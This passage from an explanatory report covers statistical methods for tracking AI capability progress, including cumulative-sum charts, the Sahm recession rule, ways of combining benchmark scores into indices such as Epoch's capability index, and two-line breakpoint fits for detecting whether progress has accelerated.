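Control charts come from factories, where a machine may produce hundreds of parts a day. A model family with quarterly releases would take 92 years to produce 370 observations. At that rate, the run lengths of 44 and 10 observations after a real change correspond to 11 years and two and a half years, so limits that strict are impractical for following AI progress.

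Looser limits give faster alarms but remove most of the cumulative sum's advantage. Suppose an evaluator with a short series watches only for improvements and accepts a false alarm once in 20 releases, or every five years. A single-point limit would then be 1.645 standard errors above the expected value and would detect a shift of one standard error after 3.9 releases on average. A cumulative sum with an allowance of 0.5 and the same false-alarm rate would take about 3.4 releases, only half a release less.

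The textbook figures also assume that the expected value is known. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide to another company's statistics software, warns that its calculators treat the mean and standard deviation as known, which is unlikely in real use. For AI models, the expected value also changes over time. If we chart the worked case against a fixed target of 50, the deviations grow by half a standard error per release. Steady progress alone, without any noise, then brings the cumulative sum to a limit of 5 at release 5.

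The remedy is to chart deviations from a trend. The evaluator fits a line to earlier releases, extends it to the next one and charts the difference between the observed and predicted scores. While progress stays on trend, these differences scatter around zero, as the textbook requires. If the family's gain then doubled from 2 to 4 points per release, the next five scores would, without noise, be 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points above the old line, and the cumulative sum would reach 5 at the fifth release. A fit that allows the slope to change can test for such a change more directly.

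A line fitted to only a few releases may predict poorly. In the worked case, the line through the first four scores is too steep and predicts 63.5 for release 4. The observed score of 54 is 9.5 points lower, or 2.4 times the test's standard error, even though the family is exactly on its true trend.

The chart has to allow for the uncertainty in the line. For a line fitted to n releases, the standard error of the next deviation is

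σ√(1 + 1/n + (t − m)²/S)

where σ is the standard error of one score, t is the number of the new release, m is the mean of the earlier release numbers and S is the sum of their squared distances from m. For release 4 this is 6.3 points, so the deviation of 9.5 is only 1.5 standard errors and no great surprise. With eight earlier releases, the figure for the next one falls to 5.1.

The evaluator also needs to keep the trend line fixed for a while. Refitting it after each release lets the newest scores pull it upwards, so a real acceleration gradually becomes part of the trend and the deviations shrink. However, any error in a fixed line's slope produces deviations that grow with every release.

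Changes to the test are harder to handle. If a new harness adds 4 points to every score, the cumulative sum changes as it would after a real 4-point improvement, and an average that spans the change mixes two scales. A trend line fitted to the old scores can't distinguish the harness change from real improvement either. The evaluator has to run some old models on the new version to estimate the difference, or start a new chart.

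### Averaging checkpoints within one training run

Smoothing works better within a single training run, where measurements are plentiful and the test stays the same. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. They usually compare models on the final checkpoint alone, but scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. Heineman and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI report in *Signal and Noise* that scores on ARC Challenge, a science test, spanned 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models.

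The team asked whether averaging scores over the last few checkpoints would help developers choose training data. A developer with several candidate datasets can train a small model on each, then use the best-performing dataset for the large model. This works only if the datasets rank in the same order for large models as for small ones. The team used models trained on 25 datasets and measured the share of dataset pairs in which the same dataset gave better results at both 60 million and one billion parameters.

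On the average of 30 benchmarks, the final checkpoints agreed for 68.9% of pairs. Averaging the small models' checkpoints raised this to 70.7%, and averaging both sizes raised it to 71.3%. Results on single benchmarks were mixed. Agreement on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose from 92.4% to 94.0%. The paper says that all but two tasks improved, but its table shows small falls on five benchmarks when both sizes are averaged.

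The team also used small models to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. Averaging the small models' checkpoints made the prediction more accurate on 20 of the 30 tasks. The relative error fell from 7.5% to 3.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but rose from 7.7% to 8.9% on HumanEval.

These gains are modest but require no extra training, since the checkpoints already exist. Averaging also adds little lag, because a model's ability changes much less over its last few checkpoints than between one release and the next. It doesn't remove other kinds of noise, such as variation from a model's random starting values or the order of its training data. Changing the measure helped more in another of the team's experiments. Scoring the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, instead of counting right answers, raised agreement between models of 150 million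 and one billion parameters from 77.0% to 83.7% on the 30-benchmark average.

### The Sahm rule

Economists have a well-known threshold rule for a smoothed series. The *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* signals the start of a US recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.50 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous 12 months. Claudia Sahm, then at the Federal Reserve, chose a three-month average because the monthly rate often fluctuates too much.

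Sahm designed the rule in 2019 to decide when the government should send people money. In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, she proposes lump-sum payments worth 0.7% of GDP as soon as the rule gives a signal. The Hamilton Project, a policy group, says the payments would offset about half of the slowdown in consumer spending. A quick signal matters because the official committee announced the last six recessions an average of 6.3 months after they began (Michaillat, 2025, *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*).

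The Sahm rule is faster. *Has the Recession Started?* (Michaillat and Saez, 2024) finds that it detected the nine recessions between 1960 and 2022 with an average delay of 2.1 months and no false alarms. A three-month average accounts for one month of delay when the series rises steadily. *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) describes a slightly worse record, with a false alarm in November 1976 and signals in December 1959 and October 1969 that came before the recessions began. The two accounts probably differ because of their data. Michaillat and Saez use unrounded rates, and the government revises its seasonal adjustments every January. Because of these revisions, Sahm publishes a separate series, *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, based on the figures available at the time.

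The good record is also less impressive than it looks, because the cut-off is based on the same historical data. Michaillat and Saez say that 0.5 is the lowest value that gives no false alarms over 1960–2022. The indicator came right up to 0.5 in June 2003 without a recession. They also find that the rule fails before 1960.

The rule gave a signal in July 2024. The rounded unemployment rates for May, June and July were 4.0, 4.1 and 4.3%, which average 4.13%. The lowest three-month average of the previous year was 3.60%, so the indicator was 0.53. With unrounded rates, Michaillat and Saez get 0.49 for July, just under the cut-off, and 0.54 for August. If Sahm's payment scheme had been law, this rounding difference of 0.04 points would have determined whether payments began in July or a month later.

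On the day of the signal, *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) reported that Sahm herself did not believe a recession had begun. Unemployment rises when firms cut jobs, but it also rises when new job seekers arrive faster than employers can hire them, and immigration had been high. Fortune (2024) summarised an article in which she explained that the rule can't distinguish between these causes. The Congressional Research Service found that people who had lost their jobs accounted for almost two-thirds of the past year's increase in unemployment, and people entering or re-entering the labour force for about a third.

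Michaillat, writing in October 2026, treats the slowdown of 2023–24 as a false alarm by many detection rules. A longer average would not have prevented it, because unemployment really had risen and the error was in interpreting the rise.

Michaillat and Saez had tried to improve the Sahm rule by adding job vacancies, which normally fall in a recession. They use the smaller of two changes, the rise in unemployment and the fall in vacancies, so a blip in only one of them has no effect. With less noise, they could lower the cut-off to 0.3 and reduce the average delay to 0.8 months. They also set an upper cut-off of 0.8, above which they treat a recession as certain, and convert values in between to probabilities. The August 2024 figure of 0.54 gave a recession probability of (0.54 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.3), or 48%. This was more cautious than the Sahm rule, which simply signalled a recession, although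 the new indicator had crossed its lower cut-off as early as the spring.

Michaillat later searched a much wider set of 95,832 indicators, built from unemployment and vacancies with different averages, comparison periods and weights. Only 1,028 identified all 15 recessions between 1929 and 2025 without error, and none of the 4,356 that used unemployment alone did. To guard against choosing a rule that merely fitted the past, he had each selection method pick a rule from earlier data and tested it on the next recession. Even so, the rule his procedure would have used from 1995 to 2022 misclassified the 2023–24 slowdown as a recession. He had an advantage that AI evaluators lack, since unemployment and vacancy rates have no long-run trend to remove.

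A cut-off that works for one series may also fail on another. The Sahm indicator performs poorly in Japan with the same 0.5-point cut-off, according to *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026), although Michaillat notes that similar rules work well in other countries. Some economists applied the rule to individual American states. Sahm objected that this would put 20 states, with more than 40% of the country's labour force, in recession, when she thought unemployment had risen partly because a strong economy had attracted immigrants.

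## Combining many benchmarks into one index

A moving average reduces noise by including older results, so it lags behind progress. Averaging a model's scores on different tests also reduces noise, but without the lag, because all the scores are current. This removes less noise when the tests' errors are more strongly correlated.

### How much averaging helps

Suppose m tests have the same error variance, and the errors of any two tests have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average score is then the variance of a single test multiplied by

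(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

With ten tests and independent errors, the factor is 1/10, and the standard error falls to 32% of a single test's. If ρ is 0.3, the factor is 0.37 and the standard error falls only to 61%. The table gives the standard error as a percentage of a single test's.

| Number of tests | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 73% | 86% |
| 10 | 32% | 61% | 80% |
| 40 | 16% | 56% | 78% |
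| Unlimited | 0% | 55% | 77% |

As the number of tests grows, the factor approaches ρ, so adding tests cannot remove the error they share. Tests can share error because they use the same unsuitable harness or the same unreliable AI judge, for example. At a correlation of 0.3, going from ten tests to forty reduces the standard error by only 5 percentage points.

A high correlation between scores doesn't imply a high ρ. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and the correlation was nearly as high across fields as within them. But much of it arises because newer models do better than older ones at almost everything.

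Averaging also changes what we are estimating. The average score estimates the average of the tests' underlying levels, which depends on which tests are included. Fifty tests of school mathematics would give a very precise figure for school mathematics and little information about anything else.

### Four ways to combine scores

The simplest method is to take the mean of the percentage scores. This counts a point on every test equally, which gives more influence to tests on which models differ widely. Standardised scores correct for this by measuring each result in standard deviations from the models' average on that test. Average rank uses only the order of the models on each test, ignoring the size of the gaps between them. Win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, gives the same order as average rank when every model takes every test and there are no ties.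 Another method fits a statistical model that estimates each AI model's capability and each test's difficulty.

In the following invented example, model A is better at mathematics and coding, and model B is slightly better at everything else. Model C is cheaper and specialises in mathematics and coding.

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Coding | 55 | 45 | 50 |
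| Reading | 90 | 92 | 60 |
| Science | 80 | 83 | 55 |
| Law | 70 | 74 | 50 |

Under two of the methods, adding C reverses the order of A and B, even though C is worse than A on every test and has a lower average than B.

| Method | Leader with A and B only | Leader with C added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | A, 71.0 to 66.8 | A, 71.0 to 66.8 |
| Standardised scores | B, 0.20 to −0.20 | A, 0.84 to 0.01 |
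| Average rank (lower is better) | B, 1.4 to 1.6 | A, 1.6 to 1.8 |
| Tests won head to head | B, 3 to 2 | B, 3 to 2 |

With only two models, standardising turns every lead into the same gap, so B wins because it leads on three of the five tests. Adding C, which scores low in reading, science and law, increases the standard deviations on those tests and shrinks B's small leads there to almost nothing. The order by average rank reverses instead because C comes between A and B in mathematics and coding, which pushes B down to third place on those tests.

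A fitted scale that treats all five tests as equally good at separating models also puts A first. It gives the most weight to scores near 50%, where a change in ability has the largest effect on the score, and A's big leads are in that range.

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares such a collection of tests to an election, with models as candidates and tests as voters. It applies a 1950 theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of votes. One condition is that the order of two candidates must not depend on a third. The theorem applies to rankings, so it does not rule out taking a plain mean of scores, but doing so requires assuming that points on different tests are worth the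 same.

Zhang and Hardt examined seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. They measured diversity, which is how much the component tests differ in how they rank the models, and sensitivity, which is how much the overall ranking shifts after a change that shouldn't matter. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), a software package that makes these measurements, gives adding weak models as an example of such a change. Zhang and Hardt found that the more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive, and that the rankings of existing benchmarks were highly unstable.

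The worked example shows why to expect this. If all five tests had put A ahead of B, no choice among these methods and no third model could have reversed their order. An index builder can therefore get a stable ranking by dropping the tests that disagree, but the index then covers less. When diverse tests produce an unstable ranking, the models probably have different strengths, and looking for a single order may be a mistake.

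Counting head-to-head wins avoids dependence on third models, but it can produce a cycle. If three tests rank the models A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two tests to one. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) cites a 1966 theorem by Amartya Sen that gives a sufficient condition for avoiding such cycles. For example, with an odd number of tests and no ties, three models cannot form a cycle if one of them never comes first. C never comes first in the worked example, so the head-to-head results give a consistent order of B, A, C.

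### How Epoch's index works

The first three methods need a fairly complete table of results, which AI developers and evaluators rarely produce. Old models have mostly not taken the new tests, and few people bother to run old tests on new models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this with a fitted scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which Epoch AI developed with researchers from Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind also paid for the work. The formula is

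score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve that METR also uses for time horizons. C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores change around that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the current scale, but different slopes, 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for the puzzle test ARC-AGI. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. A plain mean would count a 10-percentage-point gain the same on both tests, although the gain on WeirdML requires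 a much larger improvement in capability.

The method can compare models that have no test in common, as long as other models link them through shared tests. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, a middle model scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on a hard one, and a new model scores 88% on the hard test. If both slopes are 1, the middle model is 2 units above the old one, because σ(2) is 0.88. The new model is 2 units above the middle one for the same reason, which puts it 4 units above the old one. The formula also predicts that the new model would score 98% on the easy test and the old one 12% on the hard test.

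In this example, the comparison between the old and new models depends on the middle model. If its developer had trained it specially for the easy test, its lead over the old model would be overstated, and the new model's lead over the old one would be overstated by the same amount. In real data, many models link each pair of tests, so one unusual model distorts the results less.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the total squared error on the available scores, without filling in the missing ones. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because there were too few scores to link them to the rest.

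Leaving gaps empty is safe only if the missing scores would have followed the same curves as the observed ones. If developers publish favorable results and withhold the rest, the index overrates their models. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad. When a model had several results from different test settings, Ho and colleagues used the highest, which biases those scores somewhat upward, as with all records.

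The formula alone doesn't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores the same, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The team therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. On the original scale they are 0.84 units apart, so one original unit equals about 24 index points.

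After those two choices, the fit still has to estimate 253 numbers from 1,324 scores, or about five scores per number. The team therefore added L2 regularisation, a penalty that grows with the square of the fitted values, with a strength of 0.1. Without it, if every model failed a benchmark, any sufficiently high difficulty would fit the scores equally well.

### Evidence that the index measures something real

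One way to check an index is to test whether it predicts results not used to build it. Ho and colleagues compared their capability values with METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models in METR's data. On the remaining models, the line accounted for about 85% of the variation in log time horizon (R² = 0.85).

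Single benchmarks generally did worse. Only 18 of the 38 had enough models in common with METR's data, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, and high correlations are easy to get from so few.

This is good evidence that the index captures more than skill at particular tests, but weaker evidence that it can distinguish models released at about the same time. The index and the time horizon both rise steadily with release date, so they would correlate strongly across several years even if they often ranked rival models differently. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, so an error of 2 or 3 points matters.

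Ho and colleagues also checked how much the choice of benchmarks affected the results. They dropped random groups of benchmarks 100 times and refitted the scale each time. The median estimate of the frontier's rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% made almost no difference to how well the formula fitted the scores.

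The team also looked for signs that developers had trained models to do well on popular benchmarks. They estimated models' capabilities separately from benchmarks on which major developers report results and from other benchmarks. The first estimates were 0.12 units higher on average, equal to about a fifth of a year's progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result is compatible with no such training or with a modest amount of it.

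### From a single value to an interval

The 2025 article's error bars showed how far one value could move before the fit became 5% worse. They show which values are poorly determined, but they don't give a probability. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian version. It starts with a wide range of possible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, then uses the scores to work out which combinations are plausible. The published index value is the mean of a model's plausible values, and the 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

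The Bayesian version also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. If a model's expected score on a benchmark is μ, the typical deviation from it is

2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ))

where σ_b is the noise of benchmark b at an expected score of 50%. At an expected score of 90%, the deviation is 0.6 times as large. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near the ends reveal little about capability. A model that meets this condition keeps all its scores.

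The intervals are wide enough to matter when reading the top of the ranking. The table lists the four leading models in Epoch AI's data from early September 2026.

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

The four values span only 1.4 points, much less than the uncertainty about any one of them. All four are above 160, but each interval starts below 160, so if a threshold rule set at 160 counts any one of these models as having passed, there is more than a 5% chance that the result is a false alarm.

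However, overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty because they define the scale, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. An error in the measured distance between those two shifts the scores of all the leading models together, which has little effect on their order. A proper comparison of two models would use the range of plausible differences between their scores, much like a paired comparison on the same questions.

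Models near the fixed points generally have narrower intervals. GPT-5.1, at 149.6, has an interval of only 2.3 points, while the much older LLaMA-7B, at 96.0, has one of 17.8 points. The amount and quality of the data also affect the width. Qwen3-Max is at 143.8, but its interval runs from 140.5 to 157.8. The top of that interval is well above GPT-5's value, so Qwen3-Max's single value is unreliable for ranking it against other models.

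### Uneven skills

The formula gives each model a single capability value, so it can't represent a model that is strong in one field and weak in another. Ho and colleagues found such cases by comparing predicted scores with actual ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, the Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

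Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for patterns in models' benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum that accounts for the most of what remains. The first sum accounted for about half the variation and gave positive weights to all the leading benchmarks, so it looks like a measure of general capability.

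The second component gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or carries out a long task, and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that ranked highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The component was only borderline significant, and the analysis had to fill in missing scores with estimates from similar models. Still, it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on coding and long tasks, which makes it less likely to be due to chance.

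Other researchers have found different numbers of components. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, two 2023 studies disagreed: Burnell and colleagues identified three components (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilic found a single general factor. A 2026 extension of Epoch's method used four axes, with separate abilities for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single scale did. But only 6% of the cells in its results table were filled, and repeated fits gave different axes until its developers added assumptions, including one that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones. The evidence that there is more than one ability is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular list of abilities.

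The reason one component dominates also matters. Epoch's article on Claudiness describes two possibilities. A single underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case, but in the second, an index that has tracked coding or biology well for years could stop doing so as soon as a developer changed its priorities.

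### Weights, hard tests and moving values

Ho and colleagues note that their method uses a benchmark's overall score instead of results on individual questions. MMLU, a general knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, therefore enters as one score. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering them separately would roughly double its weight without adding any information.

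Average ranks have the same weakness. In the example with three models, A leads B with an average rank of 1.6 to B's 1.8. If the reading test were replaced by two tests with the same ranking of models, A and B would tie at 1.67. With three such tests, B would lead with 1.57 to A's 1.71. Results on individual questions would partly solve this problem for a fitted scale, but many benchmarks don't publish them.

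The difficulty of the hardest benchmarks is also hard to estimate. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores lie on the flat part of the S-curve, where large differences in difficulty barely change the score. For example, a score of 2% implies that a benchmark is 39 points harder than the model's capability if the slope is 0.1, but only 19 points harder if the slope is 0.2, and it is hard to tell from scores near zero which is right. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. This matters most for the strongest models, because they score near the maximum on easy tests and the index has to rely on harder ones.

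New data can also change the index values of old models. Epoch AI estimates benchmark difficulties and model capabilities together, so another model's results may change a benchmark's estimated difficulty and, with it, the estimated capability of every model that took that benchmark. In an earlier set of values, OpenAI's o3 was at 144.3 and Claude Opus 4 at 139.9. In the September 2026 data, they were at 147.1 and 143.0. Part of the increase may come from a change in how Epoch handles models with several reasoning settings, since the earlier values were for one setting each.

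Such revisions can change the measured history of progress as well as one model's score. GPT-5 stayed at 150 because it is one of the fixed points, so its lead over o3 fell from 5.7 points to 2.9. With a cut-off of 145, o3 would have fallen short on the earlier values but passed on the later ones. Anyone who uses the index for a decision should specify which edition the cut-off applies to. Claims about a change in the speed of progress, including those based on Anthropic's internal version of the index, should use scores from a single edition.

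### When an index changes its tests

An index based on average scores can change much more abruptly when its makers replace some of the tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines several benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on one version and 53 on a later one. Because the version changed, the 8-point drop is not evidence that Astra had become less capable.

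Replacing a single test can change a model's index value by several points. Suppose an index is the plain mean of ten tests, and its makers replace an old test on which a model scores 95% with a new one on which it scores 15%. The model's index value falls by 8 points. The makers may have good reason to replace the old test, because a test on which all the best models score 95% no longer helps to tell them apart.

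Comparing values from different versions can mislead. A rival that scored 57 on the later version would be 4 points ahead of Astra, but someone who compared that score with Astra's earlier 61 would think the rival was 4 points behind. With a fixed cut-off of 60, Astra would pass on the earlier version and fail on the later one.

Subtracting 8 points from every old value wouldn't reliably convert it, because the new tests may suit some models better than others. As with a change of harness, the index's makers need to score older models on the new version or start a new series. If they publish both sets of values, readers can see how the difference varies between models.

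A change of tests is less likely to look like a sharp drop in ability on a fitted scale such as Epoch's. When Epoch adds a hard benchmark, a low score on it doesn't automatically reduce a model's index value, because the method also estimates how hard the benchmark is. The old values still move a little, so both kinds of index need version numbers.

### When one dangerous skill matters

In an average, a strength in one field can offset a weakness in another. That is reasonable for someone who wants a general-purpose assistant, but it can be a serious fault when the concern is a single dangerous ability.

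Suppose an index is the plain mean of ten tests, one of which measures skill at attacking computer networks. A new model scores 90% on that test, up from its predecessor's 20%, but scores 8 points lower on each of the other nine. Its index value is then 0.2 points lower than its predecessor's, so a threshold rule applied to the index would give no warning of the large increase in the ability to attack networks.

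Epoch's index can similarly hide a skill. Cybench was the only hacking test among the 38 benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' data, so it had little influence on the overall value. Epoch AI says highly specialised models may get low index values even if they are very capable in their own field.

The general index contains some information about particular skills. Epoch found that individual benchmarks had a median correlation of 0.90 with the index, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. If the relationship is roughly linear, then even at a correlation of 0.90, the standard deviation of benchmark scores among models with the same index value would be about 44% of the standard deviation among all models. At a correlation of 0.46, the figure is 89%, so the index would hardly narrow down a model's score.

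Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber skills, on the same scale as the general one. A model that scores 155 on the general index and 160 on the mathematics index does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. The cyber index includes many tests that are not in the general index, so it provides new evidence about hacking. The mathematics and software indices use only tests already in the general index.

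Separate indices usually use fewer tests, so they are noisier. Epoch requires at least two benchmarks in a field before it calculates one. If an evaluator sets a cut-off for each of several dangerous skills and acts when any one skill exceeds its cut-off, false alarms become more common. Running more tests of each skill is a better response than averaging the skills together. The general index is still useful for deciding which models to test first, and if a model scores far higher on one skill than on the general index, that is a good reason to repeat the skill test.

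## Detecting that progress has sped up

An acceleration is a change in the slope of a series, so detecting one means estimating two slopes and comparing them. The later slope is usually harder to estimate, because a new trend contains few models when people most want to know whether it exists.

### Two lines and a breakpoint

The usual method fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. If c is a model's capability, t its release date and τ the breakpoint, then

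c = a + b₁t up to the breakpoint

c = a + b₁τ + b₂(t − τ) after the breakpoint

The slope ratio is b₂/b₁. A ratio of 1 means that the pace of progress has not changed, and a ratio of 2 means that it has doubled. Analysts can fix the breakpoint in advance or use software to find the date that best fits the data.

The eight observed scores in the worked case show how much the answer depends on the breakpoint. The family truly gains 2 points at every release, so the true ratio is 1. The table uses a simpler version of the method, which fits one line to the scores up to and including the breakpoint and another to the scores from the breakpoint onwards.

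| Breakpoint | Earlier slope | Later slope | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.05 |
| Release 3 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 0.37 |
| Release 4 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 1.89 |
| Release 5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.98 |

The rate of progress seems to have fallen by almost two-thirds if the break is placed at release 3, and to have doubled if it is placed at release 5. An analyst who tried all four possible breaks and reported the largest ratio would find an acceleration in a family whose rate of progress never changed.

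### Simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the Epoch index, tested the two-line fit on artificial data, where they knew whether and when progress had sped up. They simulated models whose capability rose in a straight line over time, with random scatter. In some runs, they multiplied the rate of progress by 2, 4 or 8 at a set date, such as the start of 2027. In a typical set-up, 600 models appeared over ten years, and each took a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The team estimated capabilities from the scores and fitted two lines with an automatically chosen breakpoint, mainly to the frontier models, meaning those more capable than any earlier model. They counted a slope ratio above a cut-off as a detection.

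With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months if all models accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

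In simulations with constant progress, the method also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Two features of the method probably explain these false alarms. Soon after a possible breakpoint, the later line is fitted to very few models, so its slope can easily be twice the true value. The computer also searches many dates for the best fit, much like the analyst who tries four breakpoints.

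An alarm from such a method is weak evidence that progress has sped up. Suppose progress doubled in speed in 10% of periods, and the method never misses a doubling. With a 38% false-alarm rate, 1,000 periods would produce 100 true alarms and 342 false ones, so only 23% of alarms would be real. At the lowest false-alarm rate, 14%, the share would be 44%. Ho and colleagues recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations to investigate further. They call it ad hoc and suggest that techniques from sequential testing, the field that produced the cumulative sum, might do better.

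The detection times also assume 600 models over ten years, or 60 a year. That is plausible for the whole industry but not for one developer, so a test of a single company's progress would take longer or raise more false alarms.

### The near miss of 2024

The team ran the same procedure on real models released since 2023 and got a breakpoint in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, or about 8 and 16 points a year on the published index. The slope ratio was 1.95, just below the cut-off of 2, so this did not count as an acceleration.

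The verdict alone would badly mislead a reader. If each slope had a standard error of 15%, their ratio would have a standard error of about 0.41 and a 95% interval from 1.1 to 2.8. That would be fair evidence that progress sped up, but almost no evidence about whether it sped up by more or less than a factor of two. Searching for a breakpoint somewhat weakens the evidence for a speed-up, because the search favours dates that make the two slopes look different.

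The choice of data matters more than the 0.05 shortfall. The team had left out models from before 2023 because only a handful had usable scores. When they put those models back, the ratio fell to about 1.7, with a break in mid-2024. A cut-off of 1.8 would have been met without the older models but not with them.

Other evidence makes a real acceleration more likely than the 38% false-alarm rate would suggest. In its original article on time horizons, METR used a different set of tasks and found that the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, a ratio of 1.75. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a plausible cause, since every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was one. The estimated break comes some months before the first of these models, but a two-line fit rarely dates a break to the exact month.

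Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, found that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated growth of 14 points a year since September 2024. The faster pace therefore lasted longer than a chance fluctuation probably would, but the industry as a whole showed no clear second acceleration.

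### Where the window starts

Analysts can also look for an acceleration by fitting a single line to each of several windows with different starting dates. METR did this for its 50% time horizon in January 2026.

| Start of the window | Doubling time | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 1.9 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 |

Whether growth has doubled in speed depends on which window is compared with the full series. Growth was 2.2 times as fast in the 2024 window as in the full series, but only 1.5 times as fast in the 2023 window. Comparing separate periods would show a larger change, because the full series includes the recent data, which shortens its doubling time. However, the shortest window has the fewest models, so its estimate is the least certain.

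METR's later correction, which reduced recent horizons by up to 20%, affects the estimated doubling time much less than the choice of window does. If it lowered the newest models' horizons by the full 20% and left those from early 2024 unchanged, two years of growth would shrink from 8.2 doublings to 7.9, and the doubling time would rise from 89 days to about 93.

In May 2026, AISI revised its assessment of progress in cyber skills because the newest models had done better on its tasks than expected from the earlier trend. It also put the doubling time of METR's horizon at 80% success at 4.2 months, or about 128 days. METR had reported a shorter doubling time of 89 days four months earlier, but that was for the horizon at 50% success, so the difference doesn't imply that progress slowed. A doubling time is hard to interpret without the success rate and the dates it covers.

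### Company thresholds written as rates

These measurements matter in practice because three leading developers define a capability threshold partly by how fast AI progresses. They worry about a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, which then produces better AI systems. Anterola and colleagues compare the wording of the developers' definitions.

| Company | Rate of progress | Baseline | Duration |
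|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Double | The rate expected without significant AI contributions | One year |
| OpenAI | Five times | Progress in 2024 | "Several months" |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially accelerating" | Historical rates | Not stated |

Anthropic explains a doubling as two years of ordinary progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each improve by a factor of 3 in a normal year, the combined improvement is a factor of 9, and a doubled rate would make it 81. Anthropic also requires that the automation of research could plausibly account for much of the doubling. Under its policy, models also meet the threshold if they can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, whatever the rate of progress.

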